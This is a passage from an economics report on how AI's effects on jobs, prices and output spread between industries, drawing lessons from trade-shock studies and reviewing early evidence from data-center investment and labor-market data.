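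The most successful forecast was also for clothing. In a separate simulation, the Commission modeled the removal of US clothing import quotas, which were due to end in 2005. It predicted that China's share of US clothing imports would grow by about 18 percentage points, to more than 30 percent by 2010. The actual share that year was close to 40 percent. The shock was unusually easy to specify because the quotas were a large, known barrier with a fixed end date. Even so, the Commission lacked adequate data to estimate how many US textile and clothing jobs would disappear.

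The USITC model, like the standard GTAP model, holds the total amount of labor fixed, so it could not have shown lasting unemployment among clothing workers.

### From tariffs to AI

Full employment is the weakness that carries over to AI most directly, since Lennox and Dixon, and Filippucci and colleagues, assume it too.

Forecasts of AI's effects also share the trade models' difficulty with new products. A CGE model calibrated to past spending scales up what people already buy. If AI makes bookkeeping cheaper, the model can predict that existing clients will buy more of it, but it has little basis for predicting that a small shop will start buying monthly cash-flow forecasts because they have become affordable. Kehoe and Ruhl could find the little-traded products in detailed customs records, but input-output tables group services into much broader categories. Leaving out new products probably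 makes the models too pessimistic about jobs within an industry that adopts AI, and may also hide new competition for other industries.

Guessed elasticities may distort forecasts more for AI than they did for trade. In Fox and colleagues' test, changing the elasticity mostly changed the size of the forecasts and left the ranking of industries nearly intact. But in Carpena and Galle's formula for wages, a wrong guess can turn a predicted loser into a winner. Trade economists have also had decades of tariff changes to study, and have learned that trade responds less to temporary price changes than to permanent ones. Early estimates of how buyers respond to cheaper AI services could likewise be too low if customers don't yet expect the lower prices to last.

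AI forecasters also face a problem like the one the USITC had with non-tariff barriers. Trade modelers entered the tariffs they could measure and missed much of the fall in trade costs. AI forecasters can measure exposure but not how far firms will adopt the technology or reorganize work around it. The trade errors mostly made the predicted changes too small, whereas AI forecasts could err in either direction.

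Other sources of forecast error apply mainly to trade. The Armington assumption describes how buyers choose between countries, which differs from how they choose between a human bookkeeper and software. Its errors would matter for forecasting where AI services come from and how firms fare against foreign rivals, but less for forecasting how a cheaper audit affects a domestic client. Tariff cuts are also small, often 7 percent or less, so other events easily obscure their effects. If AI cuts costs by much more than that, its effects should be easier to detect.

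Spain's tax reform is in some ways a closer parallel to AI than NAFTA is. The reform changed each industry's costs by a known amount, and the model calculated the effects on prices and output. If AI lowered the cost of accounting, the saving would spread through prices in the same way. This is some reason to trust a CGE model's forecast of which prices will fall, provided the modeler has a good estimate of the cost saving. There is less reason to trust its forecast of jobs, because the reform changed what firms paid in tax, while AI changes how much labor they need.

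The test of Adão and colleagues could in principle work for models of AI's effect on jobs too, but it would need differences in AI adoption between industries or regions that are unrelated to other causes of job growth. Governments often set tariffs for reasons separate from how an industry is doing, whereas firms that are growing quickly, or cutting costs to survive, may be the first to adopt AI. A model could then pass or fail the test because of which firms adopt AI.

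## Spillovers measured after the event: imports, computers and robots

Economists can also use input-output tables to measure how far a past shock spread beyond the industries it hit. A model that traces AI's effects through an economy should reproduce these past spillovers, though the estimates are not forecasts by themselves. The best-measured case is the surge of Chinese imports into the United States.

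### Chinese imports and the factories' suppliers

*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) followed employment in 392 US manufacturing industries and 87 other industries from 1991 to 2011. It measured a manufacturing industry's exposure as the growth in US imports of its products from China, relative to the size of its US market in 1991, then compared job growth in more and less exposed industries.

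Imports in an industry might rise because its American factories were failing for other reasons. To exclude such cases, Acemoglu and colleagues used only the import growth they could predict from the same industry's imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If imports of Chinese toys were rising in all eight, the cause was probably in China. They attributed 56 percent of the growth in import exposure to causes in China and left the rest out of their estimates.

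The direct effect of the import surge was a loss of 560,000 manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011, about a tenth of the 5.8 million that disappeared. To find the effect on suppliers, the study averaged the exposure of each industry's customers, weighting each customer by its share of the industry's sales. Iron ore mines, for example, sold 83 percent of their output to manufacturers, mostly steel mills. The Leontief inverse then added the exposure of the customers' customers, and so on. The input-output table dates from 1992, so the import surge could not have changed the links in it.

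| Jobs lost to Chinese imports, 1999–2011 | Manufacturing | Other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect only | 560,000 | – | 560,000 |
| With losses at immediate suppliers | 928,000 | 653,000 | 1.58 million |
| With the whole supply chain | 985,000 | 994,000 | 1.98 million |
| Whole chain, allowing for separate trends in ten branches of manufacturing | 597,000 | 670,000 | 1.27 million |

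Including suppliers makes the loss about 3.5 times as large. The figure for the 87 industries outside manufacturing is the least certain. When Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the whole supply chain's effect on those industries alone, the result was negative but could easily have been due to chance.

The estimated effect of Chinese import competition on customer industries changed sign from one version of the estimate to another, and no version was statistically significant. Two forces probably offset each other, since American firms paid less for Chinese parts, but some lost a domestic supplier that had made parts to their specifications.

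Average pay is a poor measure of such a shock. In exposed industries, the number of production workers fell sharply while their average wage rose slightly. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first, which raised the average among those who stayed.

### Which way a shock travels

Imports hurt suppliers more clearly than customers because they act as a demand shock to the industries they compete with. *Networks and the Macroeconomy* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2015) shows that, in a simple model, demand shocks travel upstream to suppliers and productivity shocks travel downstream to customers. This distinction also matters for AI.

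The model assumes that every buyer spends a fixed share of its budget on each product. If an industry becomes more productive, its price falls by the same proportion as its sales volume rises, so its revenue doesn't change. It therefore spends as much as before on its suppliers, which are unaffected. Its customers get a cheaper input, produce more and lower their own prices, which passes the gain on to their customers.

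If demand for an industry's product falls, the industry produces less and orders less from its suppliers, which order less from theirs. The model assumes that a unit costs the same to make at any scale, so the product's price doesn't change and the industry's customers are unaffected.

For productivity gains, the model gives

change in output of industry i (%) = own productivity gain (%) + Σⱼ (hᵢⱼ − 1 if j = i) × productivity gain of industry j (%)

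where hᵢⱼ is the entry of the Leontief inverse for industry i's use of industry j's output. Subtracting 1 when j = i avoids counting the industry's own gain twice. In the two-industry economy, AI that cuts the unit cost of services by 6 percent raises goods output by 0.385 × 6, or 2.3 percent, exactly as much as the price of goods falls.

This result concerns output, and it doesn't carry over to jobs as easily as Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr suggest. In their model, each industry also spends a fixed share of its revenue on wages, so if a productivity gain leaves revenue unchanged everywhere, it leaves the wage bill and employment unchanged as well. Job growth downstream would require something the model lacks, such as buyers who respond more strongly to price.

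To test the predicted directions, they used yearly data on nearly 400 US manufacturing industries from 1991 to 2009 and four kinds of shock. The two demand shocks are Chinese imports and changes in federal spending. Shipbuilders, for example, made 76 percent of their sales to the government. The two supply shocks are changes in total factor productivity and foreign inventors' patents in the industry's field, which are a sign of advances in technology worldwide. The multiplier in the table is the total effect after ten years divided by the direct effect on the industry that took the shock.

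| Shock | Main direction of spread | Multiplier for value added | Multiplier for employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | Upstream | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Federal spending | Upstream | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Total factor productivity | Downstream | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| Foreign patents | Downstream | Not calculated | Not calculated |

The directions of the effects match the theory well, although productivity gains had a small upstream effect that the simplest version of the model rules out. The effect sizes are less reliable, especially the 15.6 figure, which is large mainly because the direct effect of productivity on value added was close to zero. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr also caution that productivity growth may reflect earlier changes in demand, so they are more confident in the causal effects of imports and government spending.

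These multipliers are several times larger than those from an input-output table alone, such as the 1.23 for services jobs in the two-industry economy. The statistical estimates also include effects that don't show up in purchases, such as a supplier closing a plant that had become too small to run. They may also include unrelated problems that connected industries shared. Location does not seem to explain the estimates, because the estimated effects of supply links hardly changed when Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr allowed for shocks spreading between industries in the same areas.

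AI can reach an industry as a productivity gain or as a loss of demand. An accounting firm that prepares tax returns with AI becomes more productive, and the effects should travel mostly downstream to its clients. Its new spending on computing also helps some suppliers, an effect the simple model rules out. If clients instead replace the firm with an AI program, the firm loses demand, as a toy factory did when shops switched to Chinese toys, and its landlord and other suppliers lose business too.

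### What regional comparisons cancel out

Comparisons between industries leave out two of the channels in the accounting example: laid-off workers looking for jobs elsewhere and households having less to spend. To capture them, Acemoglu and colleagues also compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which people travel to work. A zone with many toy and furniture factories was more exposed to Chinese imports than one with many hospitals.

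When a zone's exposure rose by one percentage point, the share of its working-age population with a job fell by about 1.7 points. Nationally, this implies 2.37 million lost jobs between 1999 and 2011, almost all in exposed industries and their suppliers. If displaced workers had moved into construction, shops and other local services, employment there should have grown faster in the exposed zones, but the estimated effect was close to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that lower local spending canceled out any gain from workers changing industry.

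The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the near-zero estimate suggests, because the estimate's margin of error includes job gains in local services as large as about two thirds of the losses in exposed industries.

A comparison between regions also misses anything that affects all of them equally. Suppose a country consists of two towns of equal size, and imports hit the factories in only one. The table shows three possibilities.

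| Nationwide effect | Jobs in exposed town | Jobs in other town | Difference | National change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4% | 0% | −4 points | −2% |
| Lost income reduces spending everywhere | −5% | −1% | −4 points | −3% |
| Cheaper imports raise spending everywhere | −3% | +1% | −4 points | −1% |

The difference between the towns is the same in all three cases, although the national loss is three times as large in the second as in the third. Economists call the part of the national effect that this comparison leaves out the missing intercept, because a regression includes it in the constant term along with everything else that changed that year. Comparisons between industries leave it out too.

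Acemoglu and colleagues regard their estimate of 2.37 million lost jobs as a lower bound, because falling demand was the dominant effect within regions and probably was nationally too. This is plausible but uncertain. They acknowledge that factories in other regions may have hired more as the exposed ones shrank, and their method would miss those gains as well as any losses that spread between regions.

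Measuring the nationwide part of these spillovers requires a model of how regions affect one another, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) illustrates. The paper compared US commuting zones whose industries had adopted many industrial robots since 1990 with zones whose industries had adopted few. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to zones without robots. These figures cover all local jobs, including those in shops where laid-off workers spent less.

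But people in other zones can buy cheaper cars from the factories with robots and spend the savings locally. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to account for this trade between zones, the estimated effect halved, to 0.2 percentage points for national employment and 0.42 percent for national wages. The size of this adjustment depends on the model's elasticities.

The sign of the indirect effect can also differ between countries. According to the literature review in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (Dueñas and Mandel, 2026), research on Germany found that growth in service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots.

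Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro built a general equilibrium model of the import shock in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019). It covers 38 countries, the 50 US states and 22 industries, linked by input-output tables. The model follows workers over time instead of comparing two equilibria, and it includes the barriers they face in moving to another state or industry. The researchers set Chinese productivity growth so that the model reproduced the rise in US imports from 2000 to 2007, then removed that growth to see what would have happened without it.

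In their model, China's growth eliminated about 550,000 US manufacturing jobs, or 16 percent of the decline over those years. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated a direct effect of nearly the same size, but the match is a coincidence, because the model's figure includes the effects on suppliers and covers a period that ends four years earlier.

The two studies disagree about industries outside manufacturing. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that these industries lost almost a million jobs. In the model, construction and services gain workers, partly because they can buy cheaper Chinese inputs, and the country as a whole is better off. The regressions cannot detect a gain that reached every region. The model has no demand shortages, so it cannot produce a fall in spending that leaves people unable to find work. Better data on imports wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about nationwide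 effects that neither method observes.

This makes the measured spillovers only a partly independent test of general equilibrium models. The differences between regions and industries come from data and can be used to test a model, but any national total already depends on one.

### Productivity gains and jobs elsewhere

Autor and Salomons come closest to measuring the effects of labor-saving technology across whole economies. They define automation as productivity growth that an industry shares across many countries, so a boom in one country's steel industry doesn't count as a new technology. Besides the initial job losses, they estimate four responses: higher sales in the industry itself, changes among its customers and suppliers, shifts of activity between industries, and higher final demand as incomes grow.

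Hiring in customer industries and higher demand made up for the jobs lost in the more productive industries, but labor's share of income did not recover. The industries that automated paid less of their value added as wages, and other industries did not make up for it. A model of AI could therefore predict total employment correctly and still be wrong about who receives the income. Autor and Salomons's method also doesn't explain why labor's share fell faster in the 2000s.

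More recent technologies show a similar balance. Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains*, split the change in each industry's employment from 2012 to 2019 into three parts with an input-output table for the world economy:

jobs = labor per unit of value added × the industry's share in supply chains × final demand

They then related each part to the industry's exposure to nine groups of technologies, such as computer vision, 3D printing and e-commerce. Exposure depends on how closely patent text matches a description of the industry's work, and on how much the country had invested in computing equipment per worker. The data cover 74 countries, and the regressions use 30 manufacturing and service industries.

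None of the nine groups had a statistically significant relation with total employment. Industries more exposed to e-commerce needed fewer workers per unit of value added, but the effect on their total employment was not distinguishable from zero. In manufacturing, computer vision was associated with lower employment through productivity, but a gain through supply chains offset about two thirds of that loss. In services, computer vision was associated with more jobs that depend on foreign customers.

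Bontadini and colleagues note that these are correlations, and exposure to a technology doesn't show that an industry uses it. Some of the offsetting may also come from measuring value added and demand at current prices, because an industry that raises its prices then appears both more productive and in greater demand, even if nothing else has changed. They control for price changes common to a whole country or a whole industry, but not for those specific to one industry in one country, such as Polish furniture. The study is better evidence that the total can hide large opposing movements than that those movements cancel out.

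### Losses before gains

The opposing effects may also come at different times. The import surge paused in 2009, but industries that had faced growing Chinese competition from 1999 to 2007 kept losing jobs unusually fast until 2011. Industries' exposure in the two periods was almost unrelated, so continued import growth in the same industries doesn't explain these losses. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers saw the loss of their advantage as permanent and the pause as temporary.

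Gains may take longer still if new firms have to create them. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses US Census data on firms of different ages to study the spread of computing. From 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year together added an average of 2.78 million jobs annually, while existing firms lost almost a million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42 percent of all payroll jobs.

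That pattern alone is weak evidence about computers, because new firms always add jobs and many older ones shrink. The comparison of 84 industries is more informative. Esposito and Zhang measured exposure by combining each industry's mix of occupations in 1980 with automation patents from the following decade. The table shows the difference in employment associated with exposure one standard deviation above average, as a percentage of the industry's 1978 employment. Standard errors are in parentheses.

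| Year | Firms that existed before 1977 | Firms founded later |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.95 (1.84) | +0.82 (1.28) |
| 1998 | −9.39 (6.57) | +5.94 (7.17) |

The early loss at established firms is clear, but the later gain at new firms is smaller than its standard error, so the evidence supports only the first half of the pattern of losses followed by gains. Computers may not have caused even the early loss. In 1982 a deep recession was at its low point, and few offices had personal computers yet. The industries with many automation patents may have been the ones the recession hurt most.

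Esposito and Zhang also built a model in which established firms can use AI at once, while new products need time to develop and find customers. In the model, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent if AI suddenly becomes much more efficient. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of one percent and recover after about seven years. The eventual gain in efficiency is the same in both cases, so the pace of adoption strongly affects how far hours fall in the worst year.

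### Signs, sizes and dates for a model of AI

The signs of the measured spillovers narrow the choice of assumptions. Autor and Salomons found that employment fell in industries that became more productive but rose in their customer industries and in total. None of the four earlier versions of the two-industry example gives all three results, because in each one either total employment fails to rise or services gain jobs.

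An elasticity of 1.5 gives the right signs, with services losing 1.4 jobs, goods producers gaining 2.1, and the total rising by 0.7. Elasticities from about 1.4 to 1.75 give the same signs. This range isn't an estimate for AI, because much of the historical gain in total employment probably came from rising incomes over decades rather than from a strong response to lower prices. But a modeler can apply the same check to a full CGE model by simulating past productivity gains and discarding elasticities that give the wrong signs.

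Digital suppliers may be an exception. Dueñas and Mandel simulated a productivity gain in industries that supply digital goods and services, using a model with 163 industries and 49 countries or regions. The digital industries attracted workers from other industries, often from services, which is the opposite of what Autor and Salomons found for industries with fast productivity growth. The simulation may be right, since other firms can use digital products in place of labor and so buy many more of them as they get cheaper. But it relies on assumed elasticities and holds the total amount of labor in each country fixed, so its result should be tested against evidence on digital suppliers.

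The most useful target for the size of spillovers is the job losses at suppliers when an industry loses customers. Even in the most cautious import estimates, the losses outside manufacturing, all of them indirect, are larger than those inside it. If a model of AI had clients abandon accounting firms, and the firms' suppliers lost only a quarter as many jobs as the firms did, its spillovers would be much smaller than those from the import shock. The modeler would have to explain the difference, for instance by showing that accounting firms buy less from other industries than factories do. The employment multipliers of 4 to 6 are a less suitable target because they come from manufacturing alone and from an equation that may attribute too much to supply links.

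The evidence that customers gain is stronger than the evidence on how much they gain. The most relevant estimate, an employment multiplier of 4.4 for productivity, comes from the kind of shock whose cause is hardest to isolate.

The evidence is thinnest on how long spillovers take to arrive. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr found nearly the same multiplier for the import shock after one year as after ten. This is weak evidence that indirect effects arrive as fast as direct ones, because their equation makes both fade at the same rate, so the ratio between them could hardly have changed. The aftermath of the import surge suggests that job losses can continue for several years after a shock has stopped growing. A model of AI should be able to produce such a lag, which rules out models that only compare two equilibria. It also needs the yearly path of adoption as an input, since in Esposito and Zhang's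 simulation the same technology causes a loss about eighteen times as deep when it arrives all at once as when it arrives gradually.

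## What can be seen of AI's spillovers so far

The clearest effects of generative AI on other industries so far come from building it. Orders for data centers have raised sales and prices for makers of chips and electrical equipment. The models also predict cheaper services for the clients of firms that use AI, but this effect is much harder to find in the data.

### Orders and prices at the suppliers

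*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that investment in data centers has climbed sharply and that companies producing AI models already account for a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's output. According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centers in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. In the middle scenario, spending reaches an annual rate of $880 billion, over 2 percent of GDP, by the end of 2027.

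Building AI data centers brings orders to suppliers of computing equipment, buildings and power. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, of which roughly $27 billion is for computing equipment and $14 billion for buildings and power. The orders also reach industries further up the supply chain, and Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) reports fast growth in US demand for steel.

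Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of all data-center spending goes to imports, mainly high-tech equipment. At that rate, a $41 billion campus brings American firms about $20 billion of orders, and an input-output model that treated the whole sum as domestic demand would count about twice as many jobs as it should.

Imports also explain why the buildout has had a small effect on total output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Fed's large model of the US economy with and without the buildout and found that it has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the stock market boom that came with it brings the gain to 0.6 percent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. So a good part of AI's effect on demand may come from share prices, which an input-output table doesn't record.

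Growth accounting gives larger numbers. The St. Louis Fed, for example, estimated that AI-related investment contributed 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Such estimates add up categories of spending, while Furman's also allows for what the economy would have produced without that spending. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) subtracts net imports of computers and parts, and the resulting contribution varies considerably from quarter to quarter.

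Furman's simulation includes a spillover that tracing purchases between industries would miss. Because the US economy was already near full employment, extra demand leads the Fed to raise interest rates, which reduces business for house builders, even those who neither use AI nor sell to anyone who does. This is one model's result, but policymakers seem to be acting as it assumes. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that many Fed officials blame the data centers for faster price increases, and that many favor raising interest rates further.

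The price increases are large. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, lists several that were the highest on record.

| Product | Price rise over 12 months (%) | Month in 2026 | Records begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 26.0 | April | 1984 |
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 7.8 | February | 1995 |
| Application software | 8.5 | May | 1998 |
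| Engineering for power and utility projects | 7.3 | May | 2009 |
| Software and accessories bought by consumers | 14.5 | May | 1977 |

Lennox and Dixon's Australian model also has equipment makers, telecommunications and electricity expanding, which matches the direction seen so far. The standard input-output method fits less well because it assumes that suppliers can always produce more at the same cost. Some gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive instead of two, according to 金融界. When chip prices rise 26 percent, a million dollars buys 21 percent fewer chips, so an analyst who converted this year's orders into jobs using last year's ratio of jobs to sales would overstate the number of jobs by 26 percent.

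Higher prices also send the shock back downstream. Makers of phones and laptops need the same memory chips as data centers, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, finds that the extra costs are now reaching consumer electronics prices. The simple model by Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr excludes this effect because its prices don't move, so a change in demand affects only suppliers. US consumer prices for video, audio and computing equipment and media rose almost 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year for three years. Since January 2025, inflation in the consumer categories most exposed to data centers has run about 5 percentage points above that in the median category.

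That comparison shows that exposed products got more expensive than others. It can't show whether data centers are the only reason, since tariffs also changed in 2025. Some of the increase may also be measurement error. Dolan's *AI frenzy stokes inflation heat too* describes research that traces much of one measured jump to a 70 percent rise in the price of memory sticks. Up to half of the jump may come from errors in how statisticians record such products.

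The effect on overall inflation is visible but modest. Software and accessories make up little more than 1 percent of consumer spending, yet they added over 0.15 percentage points to annual inflation in May. Abo-Zaid (2026) estimates that AI added about 0.2 points a year between 2007 and 2025, but most of that period came before generative AI, and the index behind the estimate mixes patents, investment and data-center activity. The San Francisco Fed's *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (2026) projects that electricity will add an extra 0.04 to 0.13 points to inflation in 2030, or nearly twice that if wind and solar power grow more slowly than expected.

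### Output and jobs where firms use AI

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) uses records covering essentially all US employers to compare industries and states before and after AI tools spread, based on how exposed their mix of occupations is to AI. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output rose 7 percent. Employment rose 4 percent where AI probably needs a human collaborator and didn't change significantly where AI can do the tasks alone. Labor's share of income appears to have fallen.

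If output rose by the same 7 percent in both cases, labor per unit of output fell about 3 percent where people work with AI and 6.5 percent where AI can work alone. For employment to hold steady in the second case, customers must have bought enough extra output, which in the two-industry economy requires an elasticity of demand of about 1.75. That is the top of the range that matches Autor and Salomons's findings on past productivity gains.

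Demand probably responds less than the comparison suggests, because a consulting firm in a highly exposed state can win clients from a firm in another state. The comparison counts this as a gain although the national total hasn't changed. The results hold when Johnston and Makridis control for anything that affects a whole state or a whole industry in a given year. These controls make an unrelated boom a less likely explanation, but they also remove most spillovers from the estimates.

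A bigger worry is that the effects begin in 2021, the year before the release of ChatGPT. Johnston and Makridis attribute them to the AI tools that businesses could already buy. But many jobs that suit AI are also jobs that people can do from home, and firms that rely on such jobs came through the pandemic differently from others. Controls for each industry would remove only part of that difference.

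The most direct evidence on purchases from suppliers comes from BEA. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared industries in the top quarter of sectors by AI use in 2022 with all other private industries. They split each industry's annual output growth into contributions from purchased inputs, labor, capital and productivity, and tested whether the pattern changed in 2022 and 2023. The table gives average contributions in percentage points a year.

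| Source of growth | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–23 | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | +2.15 |
| Purchased inputs | 1.26 | 1.63 | 0.13 | 2.14 | −1.65 |
| Services among those inputs | 1.11 | 1.67 | 0.35 | 1.98 | −1.06 |
| Labor | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.76 |

The estimated effect is the change in the AI-intensive industries minus the change in the others. Highfill and Samuels conclude that AI saves on inputs, mainly services and labor. If so, some suppliers would lose business, as when a company drafts its own contracts with AI and pays its law firm less.

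But the AI-intensive industries' purchases and use of labor contributed more to growth in 2022–23 than before. The estimates are negative only because other industries sped up much more, including hotels, restaurants and transport, which were recovering from the pandemic.

The productivity estimate also looks too large for the amount of AI in use. A sector counted as AI-intensive if at least 7.1 percent of its firms had used or tested AI. For 7.1 percent of firms to add 2 points a year to their sector's productivity growth, each would have to become about 30 percent more productive every year, assuming they were of average size. When Highfill and Samuels instead sorted sectors by AI use in 2018, the productivity effect fell to 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1, but the labor saving remained. They call their results preliminary.

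Soto and colleagues divided the economy into three groups by exposure to AI and found that productivity growth in each has been fairly steady. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, but it did so before generative AI too. This comparison would miss a small effect, but it should have detected an effect of 2 percentage points a year.

Chicago Fed researchers looked at occupations instead of industries. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that employment and wages both grew between 2019 and 2024 in occupations where people can readily apply AI, judged by how they use Microsoft's Copilot. Jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated at high or moderate risk of automation did worse than low-risk ones. The study can't show whether exposed occupations would have grown faster without AI, and about three of its five years came before ChatGPT.

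### Prices and jobs among the clients

The models predict that clients of AI-using industries pay less. Software is a natural test of this because people use AI heavily for programming, but software prices have risen at record rates.

This is weak evidence against the prediction. The consumer price index for software makes no adjustment for quality, so when a program adds an AI assistant and its price goes up, the whole increase counts as inflation. Some software companies may also be charging for the computing that their new features require. And a company that writes code more cheaply can keep the savings instead of lowering its prices. The software indexes therefore mix the cost of adding AI to products with the savings from using AI to make them.

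Services such as translation, legal work and bookkeeping would give a cleaner test because their product has changed less. O'Trakoun's price indexes don't cover them. The cut in KPMG's audit fee is a direct example of a client paying less, but it is only one contract.

These studies also contain no direct evidence on clients' employment. Johnston and Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, and Broady and colleagues all sort industries or occupations by their own exposure to AI. To find an effect on clients, they would have to sort industries by how much those industries buy from AI users, much as Acemoglu and colleagues traced the effects of Chinese imports to factories' suppliers.

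A study that compares industries might not find much yet. Suppose AI made business services 2 percent cheaper each year, and a builder spent 5 percent of its costs on them. The builder's costs would fall by 0.1 percent a year, which ordinary changes in lumber prices would hide. The effect could still matter nationally, because nearly every firm buys these services, but a comparison between industries would miss most of it.

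### Young workers and where they go instead

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and employers mainly adjusted headcount rather than pay.

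The estimate controls for shocks to each firm, so a bad year at one company can't explain it. Because the estimate is relative, it doesn't measure how many jobs the country lost. An update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when technology firms are left out. The researchers still can't say definitively that AI is the cause.

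If young people can't get these jobs, more of them might be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this in the government's monthly household survey for the summer of 2026. They think 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough to show an effect. They found no spike in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate is nearly 2 points higher if it includes graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly either.

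Both results can be true. Through the job-search channel, a graduate who would have become a junior accountant may take a job in a hotel or a hospital office, which lowers employment in the exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's comparison with young non-graduates would partly hide the harm to graduates, because both groups would do worse. Their comparison with earlier summers would not, but a household survey reaches few recent graduates and could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

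Employers also seem to be adjusting more through recruitment than through layoffs. In a New York Fed survey, firms whose jobs AI may affect reported retraining staff more often than dismissing them. Slow hiring spreads the loss over many applicants, who don't appear in the layoff figures. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review from the Brookings think tank, judges the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about the size of the effect and its cause, but the gap has kept widening, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

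### Early diffusion or limited substitution

Small effects on employment make sense if AI has only begun to spread. According to 金融界, more than 40 percent of US workers use AI in their jobs, but only about 10 percent do so every day. The formula by Filippucci and colleagues roughly predicts that if a tenth of finance workers used AI intensively, the industry's productivity would rise by 1.4 percent in total (0.30 × 0.48 × 0.10). Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than half a percent a year, too little to stand out in industry data. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, even the extreme scenario differs little from the modest one before 2027.

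The other reading is that AI takes over tasks but rarely whole jobs, so employment would stay high even after AI had spread everywhere. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) uses radiology as its example. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, discuss them with others and sign the reports.

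Radiology is an ambiguous example because an aging population needs more scans, so the shortage of radiologists could exist even if each one now got through far more of them. Johnston and Makridis's finding that employment held steady where AI can work alone is ambiguous in the same way. AI may have replaced few people, or it may have replaced many while customers bought more. In an input-output model, the first case hardly changes the labor coefficient and saves clients almost nothing, while the second lowers the coefficient and raises spending throughout the supply chain.

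The evidence on young workers favors early diffusion, because their losses are largest where AI automates work and have grown as AI use has spread. The evidence on experienced workers fits limited substitution better, at least for the AI systems of the past few years. That could change quickly, since a job protected by one task AI can't do becomes vulnerable once AI can do it. Soto and colleagues cite measurements by the evaluator METR in which the length of software task that AI can complete doubles every several months.

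Firms that already use AI heavily would be a better test than national averages. If diffusion is still early, their labor per unit of output should keep falling as they give AI more work. If substitution is limited, it should level off after the first gains, even if they spend more on AI.

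## The data that are missing

US statistics don't yet show how the heaviest users of AI change their staff, purchases and prices, so modelers rely on assumptions. Even before ChatGPT appeared, Gallup concluded in a report for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, that researchers and policymakers "lack the data necessary to fully understand" how new technologies affect the labor market. It also found that no statistical agency, in the United States or abroad, collected everything they would need.

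Some gaps in the data affect the results far more than others. The table ranks five of them by how much the results change when the modeler changes the assumption that fills the gap. The ranking is rough because the tests come from different models. The second and fourth rows use the two-industry economy, which is an illustration, not a published test.

| Missing information | Results under different assumptions | Forecast most affected |
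|---|---|---|
| How much firms use AI and what it saves them | Productivity gain over ten years of 0.66% (Acemoglu) or 6.8% (Aghion and Bunel) | The size of every effect |
| How buyers respond to lower prices | Services lose 9.2 jobs or gain 1.4 | Whether the adopting industry shrinks |
| Which tasks AI automates and which it augments | Automated share of tasks from 4.9% to 12.5% (Lennox and Dixon) | Which occupations and industries lose workers |
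| What firms pay for AI | Price of services falls 6.9% or 4.7% | Savings for clients and orders for suppliers |
| Recent purchases between industries | Correlation with actual exports of −0.05 without input-output links and −0.06 with them (Kehoe and colleagues) | How effects spread along supply chains |

### How much firms use AI

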